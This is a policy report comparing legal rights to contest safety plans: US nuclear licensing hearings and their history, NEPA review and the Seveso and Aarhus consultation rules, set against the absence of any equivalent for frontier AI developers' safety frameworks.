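# Public Hearings and Rights to Challenge Safety Plans: Hazardous Facilities and Frontier AI

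## What it takes to contest a hazardous operator's safety plan

In a safety plan, the operator of a dangerous facility or the developer of a dangerous technology explains what could go wrong and how they will prevent it. In many countries, people who live near a nuclear plant or a chemical works can legally contest these plans. Depending on the country and the facility, they can comment, answer a consultation, argue their case before judges or sue. Most of these rights date from the second half of the twentieth century. The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, now write safety plans too, but it is much less clear who may contest them.

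The company behind a proposed reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Once the NRC publishes a notice about the application, a resident who lives 20 miles from the site has a fixed period to file a written request for a hearing. The period is 60 days for the most complex cases, such as a reactor of a design the NRC has not yet approved, according to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter's account of the rule that took effect on 3 December 2026.

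The request must establish the resident's standing, meaning the legal entitlement to bring the challenge. This is easy at 20 miles, because in this kind of case the NRC presumes standing for people within about 50 miles of a reactor. It is harder to write an acceptable contention, a specific objection for the judges to decide, and the request must contain at least one. The NRC's procedural rules (eCFR, *Rules of General Applicability*, as of July 2026) require the resident to state the issue of law or fact, briefly explain its basis, and show that it falls within the scope of the case and matters to a finding the NRC has to make. The resident must also support the contention with facts or expert opinion, including references, and identify either the disputed passages of the application or something the law requires that the application lacks. A general fear of radiation would fail, but an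 objection that the applicant's flood analysis ignores a particular upstream dam, with a hydrologist's statement attached, might well pass.

The company and the NRC's staff may answer the request, and the resident may reply. A licensing board, a panel of legal and technical judges, must then rule on the request. It has to grant the hearing if it finds that the resident has standing and has raised at least one admissible contention. Gayed reports that the new deadline for this ruling is 30 to 35 days after the reply. If the board grants the hearing, the resident becomes an intervenor, a party to the case who can present evidence and appeal.

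Suppose an AI company loosens its frontier AI safety framework, the safety plan in which a developer of the most capable models states which risks it tests for and what it will do when they appear. The company had promised to hold back a model with some dangerous capability until safeguards were ready, and now it promises only to consider doing so. A person worried by the change can write to the company, a legislator or a state official. But the company needs nobody's permission to revise the framework, so no filing period opens and no panel of judges has to rule on the objection.

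California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) notes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. A letter arguing that a developer's framework is too weak therefore doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law. ARI also says that, over two years, each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments, with no external standard to prevent this. That charge deserves some caution because ARI campaigns for binding federal rules and makes it only in general terms, but the legal gap exists whether or not the charge is true.

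### The forms of participation

Several arrangements fall between a hearing before judges and an unanswered letter. The table ranks them by how much power they give an outsider over the authority.

| Form | What the outsider can do | Must the authority answer? | Can the outcome bind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Read the application, the safety plan or a public notice | No. Its duty ends with publication | No |
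| Commenting | Send written views or speak at a public meeting | Sometimes. A US agency making a general rule must respond to significant comments; a remark about a single application may get no reply | No |
| Being consulted | Reply to an authority that must seek views before it decides | It must consider the reply, and in some systems explain what it did with it | No |
| Being heard as a party | File contentions, present evidence, appeal | Yes. The judges must rule on the request and on the contentions they admit | Yes, subject to appeal |
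| Going to court | Ask a judge to annul the decision or send it back | Yes. The authority must defend the decision, and the court must rule on a claim properly before it | Yes |

Public comments can change a decision, but the authority still makes it. The NRC received 33 distinct submissions on the new hearing rule it proposed in March 2026. According to Gayed, the final rule dropped both a requirement that petitioners set out more of their evidence at the start and a plan to have standing and contentions argued in separate rounds. Gayed thinks the agency made these changes to help the rule survive a lawsuit. If so, the changes were partly a response to the prospect of litigation, not only to the comments.

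The name of a procedure is a poor guide to its strength. For almost 70 years US law has required a hearing on reactor licences whether or not anyone objects, and the NRC long used it to check that its staff's review was sufficient (Federal Register 2026). Under a new policy, the NRC will hold that hearing about 30 days after it accepts an application for review, usually near the site. The public will have up to three hours to comment, at five minutes a speaker, and then two weeks to submit written comments, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Mandates Hearings for All Reactor Licenses*. The citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert objects, in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing*, that the safety and environmental reviews do not yet exist at that point and that the hearing produces no findings and binds nobody. On that description, the hearing belongs in the table's second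 row. It does give neighbours an early look at the applicant, and they can still ask for a contested hearing before judges.

Even a contested NRC hearing allows two kinds of participation. A member of the public who is not a party may make a written or oral statement to the board, which the NRC calls a limited appearance. An intervenor is a party and can demand a decision.

Courts have the strongest remedy, because a judge can annul a licence, but they usually decide only whether the agency acted lawfully and reasonably, and seldom whether the reactor is safe. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which governs US nuclear licensing, gives the agency unusually wide discretion. NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards* cites several cases in which courts have said so. A federal appeals court recently also sided with the agency, letting the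 NRC rely on a generic environmental analysis when it renews plants' licences (Patel 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*).

### Four conditions for a challenge

To challenge a safety plan, there must be a decision that someone can stop or change, a document to test, a person entitled to object, and a body that can rule on the objection. This report uses that list to compare regimes that otherwise have little in common, such as those for hazardous facilities and frontier AI. No statute contains the list, and no court applies it as a test.

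Licensing gives objectors a decision to contest. A reactor company writes its own safety analysis, but it cannot build until the NRC accepts that analysis. The NRC can refuse or attach conditions, so an objection raised before it decides can still affect the outcome. A safety plan that a company both writes and adopts needs no outside approval and takes effect when the company chooses.

AI has recently come close to having such a decision. In June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. People might want to contest a government's decision about holding back a model, whether they think it too strict or too lax. But an informal request need not come with a public application, a notice or a deadline for objections.

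The two cases are most alike in public access to the document. Anyone can read a published safety framework, much as the resident can read the reactor application, and state disclosure laws make more information public. But the resident can be admitted to a hearing by showing that the application omits something the law requires. Where no law requires a framework's contents to be adequate, a gap in it may be alarming without being a legal defect.

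Standing determines who may object. To have it in a US federal court, a challenger must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete harm of their own (injury). The harm must be traceable to the action under challenge (causation), and a ruling in the challenger's favour must be likely to cure or prevent it (redress).

The NRC does not have to use the courts' test for standing, but it chose to in 1976. According to the NRC history, it reasoned that a case benefits from a party with something real at stake, and that "a mere academic interest" was not enough. The same ruling allowed boards to admit, at their discretion, people who lacked standing but could contribute something useful. Boards can still do this, but only after someone else has established standing and had a contention admitted, and they must weigh the help a newcomer might give against the risk of delay. A state, local government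 or federally recognised tribe with the reactor inside its boundaries needs no further proof of standing. These rules all start from a physical site. A person worried about an AI framework may fear a harm as grave as a meltdown but share the exposure with everybody else, which makes it hard to say who in particular is injured.

The resident can turn to the licensing board for a ruling. The board has power over the outcome and a standard to apply, because Congress told the agency to license only what is consistent with public health and safety. A tribunal for AI frameworks would need both. ARI's proposed minimum conditions for a federal law would largely supply them: mandatory standards set by the government, public evaluation results, and a defined procedure for pausing or prohibiting a model's deployment. These conditions would provide a decision, documents and a body that can rule, but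 no person entitled to bring a challenge, because none of them gives a member of the public the right to start the procedure.

### Arguments for and against participation

Defenders of public hearings usually begin by arguing that outsiders with a grievance may find errors that the operator and regulator missed. An operator has reasons to view its own plan favourably, and the regulator's staff may share its assumptions. The Commission took roughly this view in 1976, when it called public participation "a vital ingredient to the open and full consideration of licensing issues". A licensing board made a related point in 2009, in a dispute over whether neighbours should have to show that an accident was likely before they could be heard. The board observed that the only accident estimate available to the neighbours at that stage was the applicant's own. Requiring them to disprove that estimate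 first would have protected the applicant's claims from the scrutiny a hearing is meant to provide.

Fairness is a separate argument for hearings, and it would hold even if outsiders never found a mistake. People near a plant bear a risk that others impose on them, often for the benefit of customers far away, and they have a claim to be heard before that risk is imposed. The Atomic Energy Act reflects this claim by granting hearings to any person "whose interest may be affected". Hearings can also give a decision legitimacy, because people may accept a decision they dislike if they had a real chance to oppose it. The 1976 ruling mentions public confidence too. This benefit is the easiest to lose, since a hearing that cannot change anything may create more distrust than no hearing.

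These reasons favour different challengers. If the aim is to catch errors, the best intervenor may be a retired engineer 2,000 miles away. If it is fairness, the neighbours should be heard, whether or not they are experts. If it is legitimacy, the challengers should be people whom the wider public would recognise as speaking for it. A single hearing on a reactor can serve all three aims tolerably well, because the neighbours are the public most concerned and can hire the engineer. With AI, the groups do not overlap in this way, and a procedure that suits one may do little for the others.

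The main objection to hearings is delay. The NRC history cites a 1981 article by James Quirk and Katsuaki Terasawa, who found that reactors entering licensing in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to reach commercial operation. Reactors entering in 1968 took seven years and one month, and the forecast for 1970 applicants was more than twelve years. Quirk and Terasawa argued that intervenors tended to lengthen the process. An NRC lawyer writing the same year considered the structure of hearings a significant cause among several. It is unclear how much of the increase was due to hearings, because the later cases were still under way when the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, raised safety questions that would have needed answers even without hearings. The history is also the agency's own account of why it tightened its rules.

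Delay also costs far more at some times than at others. In 1981 the Commission feared that hearings would outlast construction, leaving finished plants idle at a cost that could reach billions of dollars. A hearing held while engineers are still reviewing the design may delay nothing. The 2026 rule follows this logic. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that hearings start under the rule once a board admits a contention, instead of waiting for the staff's technical review.

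The direct expense of contested hearings is smaller than the argument over it might suggest. According to NRC estimates relayed by Gayed, about 15 proceedings a year draw hearing requests, boards grant about 60% of those requests, and about a third reach an evidentiary hearing. Applicants, petitioners and the NRC together spend $59.9 million a year on contested cases under the old procedures, or about $4 million for each proceeding that draws a request. The NRC expects the new rule to cut the total to $46.5 million. Gayed, who writes for investors and welcomes the rule, calls the sums modest and thinks the rule's value lies in the time it saves, which would make the complaint about cost mostly a complaint about delay.

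Critics also worry about capture, the risk that well-organised groups will use the procedure for their own ends while most of the affected public does not take part. A national organisation opposed to nuclear power can keep lawyers and experts on call, which a resident with a job cannot do. The Commission told its boards in 1981 that having fewer resources does not excuse a party from its obligations in the hearing. The applicant automatically becomes a party whenever someone requests a hearing, and it starts with the largest file. Remedies for delay can make this imbalance worse. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in its nuclear blog *Up & Atom*, expects the 2026 deadlines to require more effort earlier in a case. People without lawyers may still represent themselves, but they will have to find experts, such as hydrologists, sooner.

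## Nuclear licensing hearings in the United States, 1954 to 1980

Americans have had a right to hearings on reactor licences since 1954, when Congress ended the federal monopoly on atomic energy and let private companies run reactors under licence. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Commission to hold a hearing at the request of anyone "whose interest may be affected" by a licensing case, and to admit that person as a party. The Commission based both of its entry tests on this provision, reading "interest" to require standing and "request" to require at least one contention. According to the lawyer Dean Hansell's guide for would-be intervenors, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings* (1982), no other federal regulator required contentions. A federal appeals court upheld the requirement in 1974.

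Organised opponents made little use of the right at first. According to *Uranium Triangle* (2022), the electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shared an interest in the status quo, and new citizens' organisations and enterprising politicians split them apart in the 1970s. Linda Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), found that well-funded opposition groups took part in none of the seven construction-permit cases in its sample that ended in 1967, but in all four that ended in 1971.

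According to the D.C. Circuit's *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, Afl-Cio v. United States* (1960), labour unions had earlier opposed one reactor's construction permit on the theory that building the reactor would lead to running it, and running it would injure them. The Commission answered that a permit was only "a step toward a license". In 1961 the Supreme Court confirmed that the agency could issue construction permits while safety questions were still open. The agency might therefore tell an objector at the permit stage that it would settle the matter later, when the utility would already have spent heavily on the plant.

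### From application to appeal

In the 1970s, a case began when a utility applied for a construction permit. The application included a preliminary safety analysis report, which served as the safety plan and contained early designs for the reactor and its emergency plans. The staff checked that the application was complete and announced it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Would-be intervenors usually had 30 to 60 days after the announcement to file a petition.

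*Innovation and Atomic Energy* (Cohen, 1979) describes four parallel reviews. The staff conducted three, covering safety, environmental effects and competition in the electricity market. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a statutory panel of experts, conducted a separate safety review. The environmental review became serious only after the 1971 court ruling in the Calvert Cliffs case.

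The licensing board then held a prehearing conference to decide who could take part and on which contentions. The staff often met petitioners beforehand to negotiate the wording of their contentions. Hansell warned that the staff used these meetings to trim open-ended or difficult objections and to learn the petitioners' case, though intervenors could learn something too. After exchanging documents and written questions, the parties called witnesses and cross-examined each other's. A lawyer usually chaired the board, with a nuclear engineer and an environmental scientist as the technical members. The losing side could go to an appeal board, then to the Commissioners, then to a federal court. When the plant neared completion, the utility also needed an operating licence. Since 1962, the law had required a hearing at that stage only if somebody requested it.

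The Bailly plant in Indiana went through nearly all of this. Its owner applied for a permit in 1970 and received it 45 months later. The intervenors argued that construction would alter the groundwater and permanently damage the national lakeshore park next door. The licensing board heard the evidence and rejected the claim, and the appeal board agreed. A federal appeals court threw out the permit in 1975, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, and the appeals court then upheld the permit. Construction stopped several times. The intervenors lost, but the utility later cancelled the plant. Hansell attributes the cancellation to weaker demand for power, rising costs and growing doubts about a reactor 20 miles from Chicago. Delay may have given those pressures time to build, but nobody knows what the utility would have done without the litigation.

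### Objections without evidence

To enter a case, an intervenor had to state the basis of each contention "with reasonable specificity". According to the NRC history, the licensing board asked whether the contention was specific, whether it had a stated basis, and whether it raised an issue that an individual licensing case could settle. The board could not consider whether the contention was correct, or even whether a real dispute existed. Intervenors did not need evidence, and boards were even more lenient with filings by people without lawyers. Some intervenors copied contentions from another reactor's case. Others had no witnesses and hoped to make their case by cross-examining the utility's witnesses. One argument for the low standard was that petitioners had to file before the staff had published its safety evaluation.

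Boards sorted the objections after they were filed. At Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina, one group listed 223 issues and the board let about a dozen into the hearing. In the Shearon Harris case, intervenors proposed about 500 contentions and the board admitted 60 for discovery (the exchange of information before a hearing). After two years of negotiation, the parties litigated only about 10. The Harris numbers come from a 1985 ruling, when the plant already had its construction permits but the old test for admitting contentions still applied. The NRC cites the case to show what was wrong with that test, so it is probably an extreme one, but it illustrates how long the sorting could take. A 1989 rule later moved much of the sorting to the start by requiring facts or expert opinion in support of each contention.

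Intervenors could join hearings easily, but boards refused to hear direct attacks on the Commission's regulations, which they called "generic" issues, unless the intervenor had evidence of immediate danger. For example, regulations at the time capped a person's yearly exposure from a plant at 0.5 rem, a unit of radiation dose. An intervenor could not argue that this cap was too high, but could argue that a particular plant failed to keep its releases "as low as is reasonably achievable", which the regulations also required. Boards often admitted an objection about a plant's releases, then dismissed it when the argument turned to the cap itself.

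Taking part was also difficult for groups that had been admitted. Cohen cites an estimate that a full intervention against a construction permit cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Carolina Environmental Study Group intervened in the case over Duke Power's Catawba plant without a lawyer. It agreed to a quick hearing on written evidence, then asked the board to take official notice of journal articles about radiation. The board refused because official notice covers only generally accepted facts, so the group could present none of the radiation research it had collected. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, reformers proposed a public counsel to help address these problems.

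### Pebble Springs

A 1976 ruling on two reactors that Portland General Electric planned at Pebble Springs adopted the courts' tests for standing. Petitioners could intervene by right if they showed that they were likely to suffer an injury themselves and that the injury fell within the "zone of interests" that the statute protects. A complaint about an ugly view, for example, would fail under a law that covered only safety.

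The courts' tests come from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real disputes between parties with a stake in them. The tests did not bind the NRC because it is not a federal court. Its duty to hold hearings comes from section 189a, which sets a minimum, and the Commission found "no legal impediment" to admitting more people than a statute requires.

In practice, standing depended mostly on how close to the plant a person lived or worked. Hansell reports that boards granted standing to people who lived or worked 30 to 40 miles from a plant, and in one case 45. They denied it to people whose only connection was eating food grown within 50 miles, and to the owners of a farm 10 to 15 miles away who rented it out and visited occasionally. They also generally denied it to electricity customers worried about their bills.

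The courts could also apply their tests broadly. In 1978 the Supreme Court let opponents of a Duke Power plant challenge the federal law that capped the industry's liability for accidents. The cap itself would not have hurt them, but the Court found a sufficient causal link because it accepted that the plant would not be built without the cap and that the plant could harm their environment.

Anyone who failed these tests could ask the board to admit them at its discretion. In Pebble Springs, the Commission listed six factors for boards to weigh, though they could consider others. The factors favouring admission were the help the petitioner could give in developing a sound record, the nature and extent of their interest, and the effect a decision might have on it. The factors against were the availability of other ways to protect that interest, the extent to which existing parties already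 represented it, and the risk of broadening or delaying the case. The Commission put particular weight on whether the petitioner could contribute on substantial issues that nobody else would properly raise. Boards could limit intervenors admitted this way to the issues they had named.

The last two factors were hard to satisfy together, a problem Hansell noticed in the similar test for late filers. Petitioners who raised new issues broadened the case, while those who raised familiar ones found another party already there to argue them. In 1981 James Tourtellotte, the NRC's assistant chief hearing counsel, made the opposite complaint, that boards admitted too many people this way, on vague standards and without giving reasons. He wanted to abolish the practice.

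### What intervenors changed

Cohen provides the most systematic evidence on what the hearings achieved. She used the agency's published decisions on 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974, leaving out additional units with the same history as the first at their site. She recorded who intervened, sorted the issues into six kinds, and noted how each one ended. She then used a regression, which estimates what each factor adds while holding the others constant, to explain the number of months between application and permit by the year of application and the kinds of issue raised. The table combines the two sets of results from Cohen's article. Its third column includes issues that the board put off or sent elsewhere. The standard error measures uncertainty, so an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

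| Issue raised by intervenors | Issues decided | Intervenors lost | Months added to permit time (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the environmental review | 25 | 21 | 6.4 (3.4) |
| Cooling systems and other environmental effects | 22 | 14 | −2.2 (2.9) |
| Safety in normal operation | 24 | 20 | 0.5 (3.3) |
| Accidents and emergency cooling | 18 | 18 | 11.2 (3.5) |
| Quality assurance, evacuation and security plans | 14 | 14 | 7.1 (3.2) |
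| Procedure | 40 | 21 | −3.7 (2.9) |

Intervenors lost about three quarters of the time. When they won, the board typically ordered more tests, monitoring or a minor change. In the thesis, only 4% of the issues raised by well-funded groups led to a major change, and no iss, raised by individual neighbours or by states acting without such a group, did. Of the four major wins, two forced utilities to install cooling towers and two were procedural. In one of the procedural wins, at Nine Mile Point in New York, environmentalists made the agency consider whether saving energy could replace the reactor. The board did so but approved the plant, reasoning that the utility could shut older plants if demand fell short. Demand did fall short soon afterwards, and the utility postponed construction by a year.

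This scorecard probably understates what intervenors achieved. It counts nine issues that boards left to another forum as losses. According to the thesis, the parties had usually settled these issues before the hearing, and some settlements may have contained concessions. The scorecard also leaves out changes that reached other plants. Repeated challenges over emergency core cooling, the system that keeps a reactor from overheating if it loses its normal coolant, helped to produce rules for every commercial reactor. After one contested review, the agency decided that too many people lived near Newbold Island, New Jersey, so the planned reactor was moved to Hope Creek.

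Some of the intervenors' effect would not appear in rulings. Cohen thought the staff prepared more carefully when intervenors were present, and Hansell said the prospect of cross-examination had this effect. He also credited intervenors with drawing attention to a water permit for the Black Fox plant in Oklahoma. The Environmental Protection Agency's original permit would have allowed radioactive discharges three miles upstream of a Tulsa suburb's water intake. Hansell was writing for intervenors, but an appeal board at the Atomic Energy Commission, which had less reason to favour them, stated in 1974 that they had been the first to raise many of the substantial issues that boards examined. Still, by 1982 the agency had never refused a utility a licence for a nuclear power plant. It did require design changes to every application it reviewed, but Cohen's data cannot show how many of these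 the staff would have ordered without intervenors present.

### Who caused the delay

The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months for applications filed in 1966 to 37.7 months for those filed in 1970, then fell to 24.2 months for those filed in 1972. Ehrlich (1979), in *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, a report for the Congressional Budget Office, estimated that each month of waiting cost $3.6 million, or about a third of one percent of a plant's construction cost. Cohen, who cites this figure, reports fuller estimates of at least twice that.

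In the simplest model in Cohen's thesis, a well-funded intervenor group added about 12 months to a case, and she estimated that the worst delays raised costs by up to 10%. But her results don't suggest that these groups were simply stalling. If they had been, cases with procedural fights, which nearly all the groups started, should have taken longer. Procedural issues had a slightly negative effect on the length of a case, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

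The long cases were those that raised accident issues, which were associated with about 11 extra months even though boards ruled all of them out of bounds. Cohen attributed this to the agency's own uncertainty about accident risks, which led boards to allow discussion of questions they could have excluded at once and staff to review them more carefully. She concluded that delay came mainly from the staff's work on important unresolved questions, and that removing those questions from hearings would not answer them.

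The 1970 applications support part of this. Five plants that nobody contested took about 30 months on average, more than double the 1966 figure, while six contested plants took about 40. New environmental reviews and a surge in applications slowed both groups. At Forked River in New Jersey, which had no opponents, the agency took 26 months to assemble a licensing board. Intervention elsewhere could also slow an uncontested case. Private groups did not contest the Hartsville plant in Tennessee, but it lost about three months when the agency suspended permits after court rulings in other cases. Cohen attributed six months of delay, partly overlapping with those three, to official ineptitude.

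The intervenors may still have contributed to the delays. They raised the accident issues, and a board might have finished sooner without that pressure. Cohen's result suggests that they slowed cases through the substance of their objections, which is easier to defend than stalling. The comparison could also overstate their effect. If opponents chose plants with difficult sites or designs, those plants would have taken longer anyway. A regression on past cases cannot fully separate these possibilities, and Cohen warned that with so small a sample, the exact sizes of her estimates might not have predictive value.

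The NRC history quotes James Quirk and Katsuaki Terasawa against intervenors, though their views were closer to hers than the quotation suggests. They wrote that intervenors lengthened licensing "on average", which fits her figure of 12 months, and Quirk had helped compile the file of decisions she used. But their *Nuclear regulation* (1981) also found that supplier bottlenecks had matched those in licensing before 1972, and that the utilities themselves had caused the delays since 1974.

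Their figures also cover a longer period, ending at commercial operation, and roughly doubled between the 1965 and 1970 applicants. Cohen's permit times account for about two of the roughly six extra years. Most of the rest came after the permit, when hearings on the operating licence normally ran alongside construction. In 1981 the Commission was worried about hearings outlasting construction and described the problem as arising "for the first time", which implies that hearings had seldom, if ever, kept a finished plant idle before then. Trends like these can show at which stage the time was added, but not what would have happened with fewer intervenors.

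Tourtellotte drew on his experience as a hearing lawyer and blamed the structure of hearings for part of the delay. A lawyer in that position can see the months spent arguing over the wording of contentions, which a regression on final outcomes would miss. But he saw the cases that went to hearing, not the suppliers' late deliveries, and he worked for the staff whose cases intervenors attacked.

Political opinion at the time leaned towards his view. Environmental Law Reporter's *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative* describes a 1978 Carter administration bill whose backers promised to cut the 10 to 12 years needed for a new plant by up to half. Energy Secretary James Schlesinger blamed administrative delay and intervenors for much of the utilities' reluctance to build. The bill failed, partly because such proposals did little about construction problems, supply shortages and the NRC's own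 inefficiency, as Environmental Law Reporter (1981) observed. By then the NRC had also suspended licensing after Three Mile Island to reconsider its safety programme. After licensing resumed, it still kept much of its staff on safety work instead of applications.

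## Environmental assessment and Seveso consultation, 1970 to 2025

While utilities and intervenors argued over emergency cooling, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) gave opponents of reactors different arguments. The act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action, such as licensing a reactor or approving a railway, before they take it. More than 100,000 federal actions a year now fall under the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025).

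Europe adopted a comparable law in 1985. It already had a directive on chemical accidents, named after the Italian town of Seveso. These laws cover far more projects than section 189a hearings do, but they mostly let an objector comment and then sue, without a licensing board to test the operator's evidence in between.

### From scoping to court

Few of the 100,000 actions get a full study. Agencies can exempt routine kinds of action, such as trail repair, that they have already found harmless. If an agency is unsure whether an action will have significant effects, it writes a short environmental assessment to find out. It must prepare a full environmental impact statement only when it expects significant effects.

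Suppose a company wanted a federal licence for a power plant on a river. Under the rules most agencies followed until 2025, the agency first announced that it would write an environmental impact statement and asked the public what to study, a step called scoping. An angler might reply that the plant's warm water would kill fish, and that the agency should consider cooling towers. The agency then published a draft statement on the plant's likely effects and the alternatives, including not building it. Anyone could comment, usually for at least 45 days. The agency had to respond to substantive comments in the final statement, by changing its analysis or explaining why it had not. It normally waited another 30 days before issuing a decision with reasons, after which the angler could sue.

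The angler would probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies. The court would ask only whether the agency had acted arbitrarily, because NEPA requires agencies to consider environmental harm but does not forbid them to cause it. She would need standing, and she would be wise to have commented first, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that challengers had forfeited an objection by leaving it out of their comments. Federal courts have historically heard only 100 to 150 NEPA cases a year, fewer than two for every thousand agency actions.

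The public's chance to comment on a draft environmental analysis is now less secure. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, rescinded its government-wide rules and left each agency to decide how to apply the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. The main permitting departments issued their own procedures that June. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) defends the change by saying that opponents had "weaponized" the law to delay permits. Under a 2023 amendment, an agency must still invite comments when it announces that it will prepare an environmental impact statement. But objectors can no longer count on a second chance to comment, on the draft analysis, unless the agency's own procedures provide one.

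### Calvert Cliffs

NEPA might have changed little in reactor licensing without a lawsuit. The Atomic Energy Commission had long maintained that it had no authority over environmental harm. Until shortly before the court ruled in that lawsuit, the Commission had considered only radiation, not the effect of a plant's hot water on a river, according to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971). After NEPA passed, the Commission's staff began to write environmental statements, but the Commission's rules limited their effect. Opponents of two reactors under construction at Calvert Cliffs, on the Maryland shore of Chesapeake Bay, challenged four of these rules in court.

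One rule let a licensing board ignore environmental questions unless a party raised them. Another excluded environmental issues other than radiation from any hearing announced before 4 March 1971, more than a year after NEPA took effect. A board also could not assess an issue such as water pollution itself if another agency had certified that the plant met that agency's standards. If a plant already had its construction permit, the Commission would not consider environmental changes until the utility applied to operate it.

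In the D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States AE Com'n* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright found that the Atomic Energy Commission's rules violated the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). He read the act as setting a flexible policy with strict procedures. The Commission could still license a plant that damaged Chesapeake Bay, but it had to weigh the damage against the benefits in each case and consider alternatives, including abandoning the project. Wright also noted that the required environmental statement allowed people who had played no part in the decision to check how the Commission had weighed the damage and benefits.

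The D.C. Circuit held that the Commission could not simply "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for parties to bring it disputes. Even when nobody objected, boards now had to examine the environmental statement, decide whether the staff's review was adequate, and reach their own view of the final balance among competing factors. The Commission had delayed applying NEPA partly because it feared a power shortage. The court accepted that urgency might justify a time limit on a particular review, but not excluding environmental issues from it.

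The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) described the decision as a warning to every federal agency, not only the Commission. The Commission issued new rules in September 1971, and boards began to add environmental hearings to cases already under way. The Maine Yankee reactor had separate hearings on safety and the environment, according to a court opinion published by Justia. After the safety hearing, the utility obtained an unopposed interim licence to run the plant at 75% power. It received a 40-year licence after the environmental hearing in September 1972.

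In Linda Cohen's study of reactor cases, intervenors had more success with objections about cooling systems and other environmental effects than with objections about accidents. But the Calvert Cliffs ruling did not stop the plant it was named after, whose reactors opened in 1975 and 1977.

### Seven County and the depth of court review

For decades, courts asked whether an agency had taken a "hard look" at environmental effects. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* explains that judges disagreed about how far the agency had to look, especially when a project's effects arose through other people's activities. The Supreme Court narrowed the question in 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

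Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railway lines, wrote an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval because it found that the Board had not sufficiently considered the extra drilling the railway would encourage in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed the decision 8–0 on 29 May 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*).

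Under Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, which Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* reproduces in part, an environmental impact statement must cover the effects of the project at hand but need not cover those of separate projects that might follow from it. Courts must give the agency substantial deference on the scope and contents of its study. Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". He also quoted a 1983 case in which neighbours of Three Mile Island tried to make the NRC consider the psychological harm of restarting the undamaged reactor there. The Court told them that NEPA did not give citizens a general opportunity to air policy objections.

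Even a successful challenger may now gain less. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out that a court need not suspend an approval while the agency repairs a faulty environmental impact statement, so construction could begin even after an objector wins the case.

Three of the eight justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Board could not lawfully reject a railway because of the oil it would carry, so it had no reason to study the oil's effects. On her reasoning, an agency that can refuse a project over such effects would still have to study them. The majority gave agencies much more discretion over how deeply they study effects, in the same year that agencies gained control over how they consult. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the ruling, together with the new administration's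 rule changes, gave individual agencies more say over the scope of their reviews.

Lower courts responded quickly to the ruling. ACOEL, a body of environmental lawyers, quotes a D.C. Circuit opinion in a pipeline case that said "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or should be. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) found deference to agencies in every aspect of the decisions it reviewed. The National Association of Environmental Professionals (NAEP) counted 13 decisions in 2025 that followed the ruling, of which agencies won 12 (92%). Danko (2026), in *Recent U.S. Case Law*, reported that agencies had also won every federal appeal decided so far in 2026, and that few challengers were filing.

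These numbers do not show how much the ruling changed outcomes. Thirteen cases are a small sample, agencies already won most NEPA appeals, and people with weaker cases may have stopped suing. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* reports that environmental plaintiffs have lost all 18 NEPA cases that the Supreme Court has decided. But each time they were defending a lower-court ruling, so the lower courts, which *Seven County* now instructs to defer to agencies, had often been more receptive.

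Challengers can still win cases about a project's own effects. The National Law Review describes an early victory for the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, although the same court rejected the group's broader challenge to the policies involved. A neighbour worried about an accident at the plant being licensed therefore has a better chance of winning than one worried about the effects of its products elsewhere.

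### The Aarhus Convention and the European directive

In Europe, the right to take part in environmental decisions is based on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty adopted in 1998 that the EU and all its member states have joined. *Environmental Rights Report* (Ritter, Tenhalter and colleagues, 2025), a guide by environmental-law organisations, sets out the convention's three groups of rights.

The first is a right to information. Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to reply. It may refuse on listed grounds such as commercial confidentiality or national security, but it must interpret these grounds narrowly and weigh them against the public interest in disclosure.

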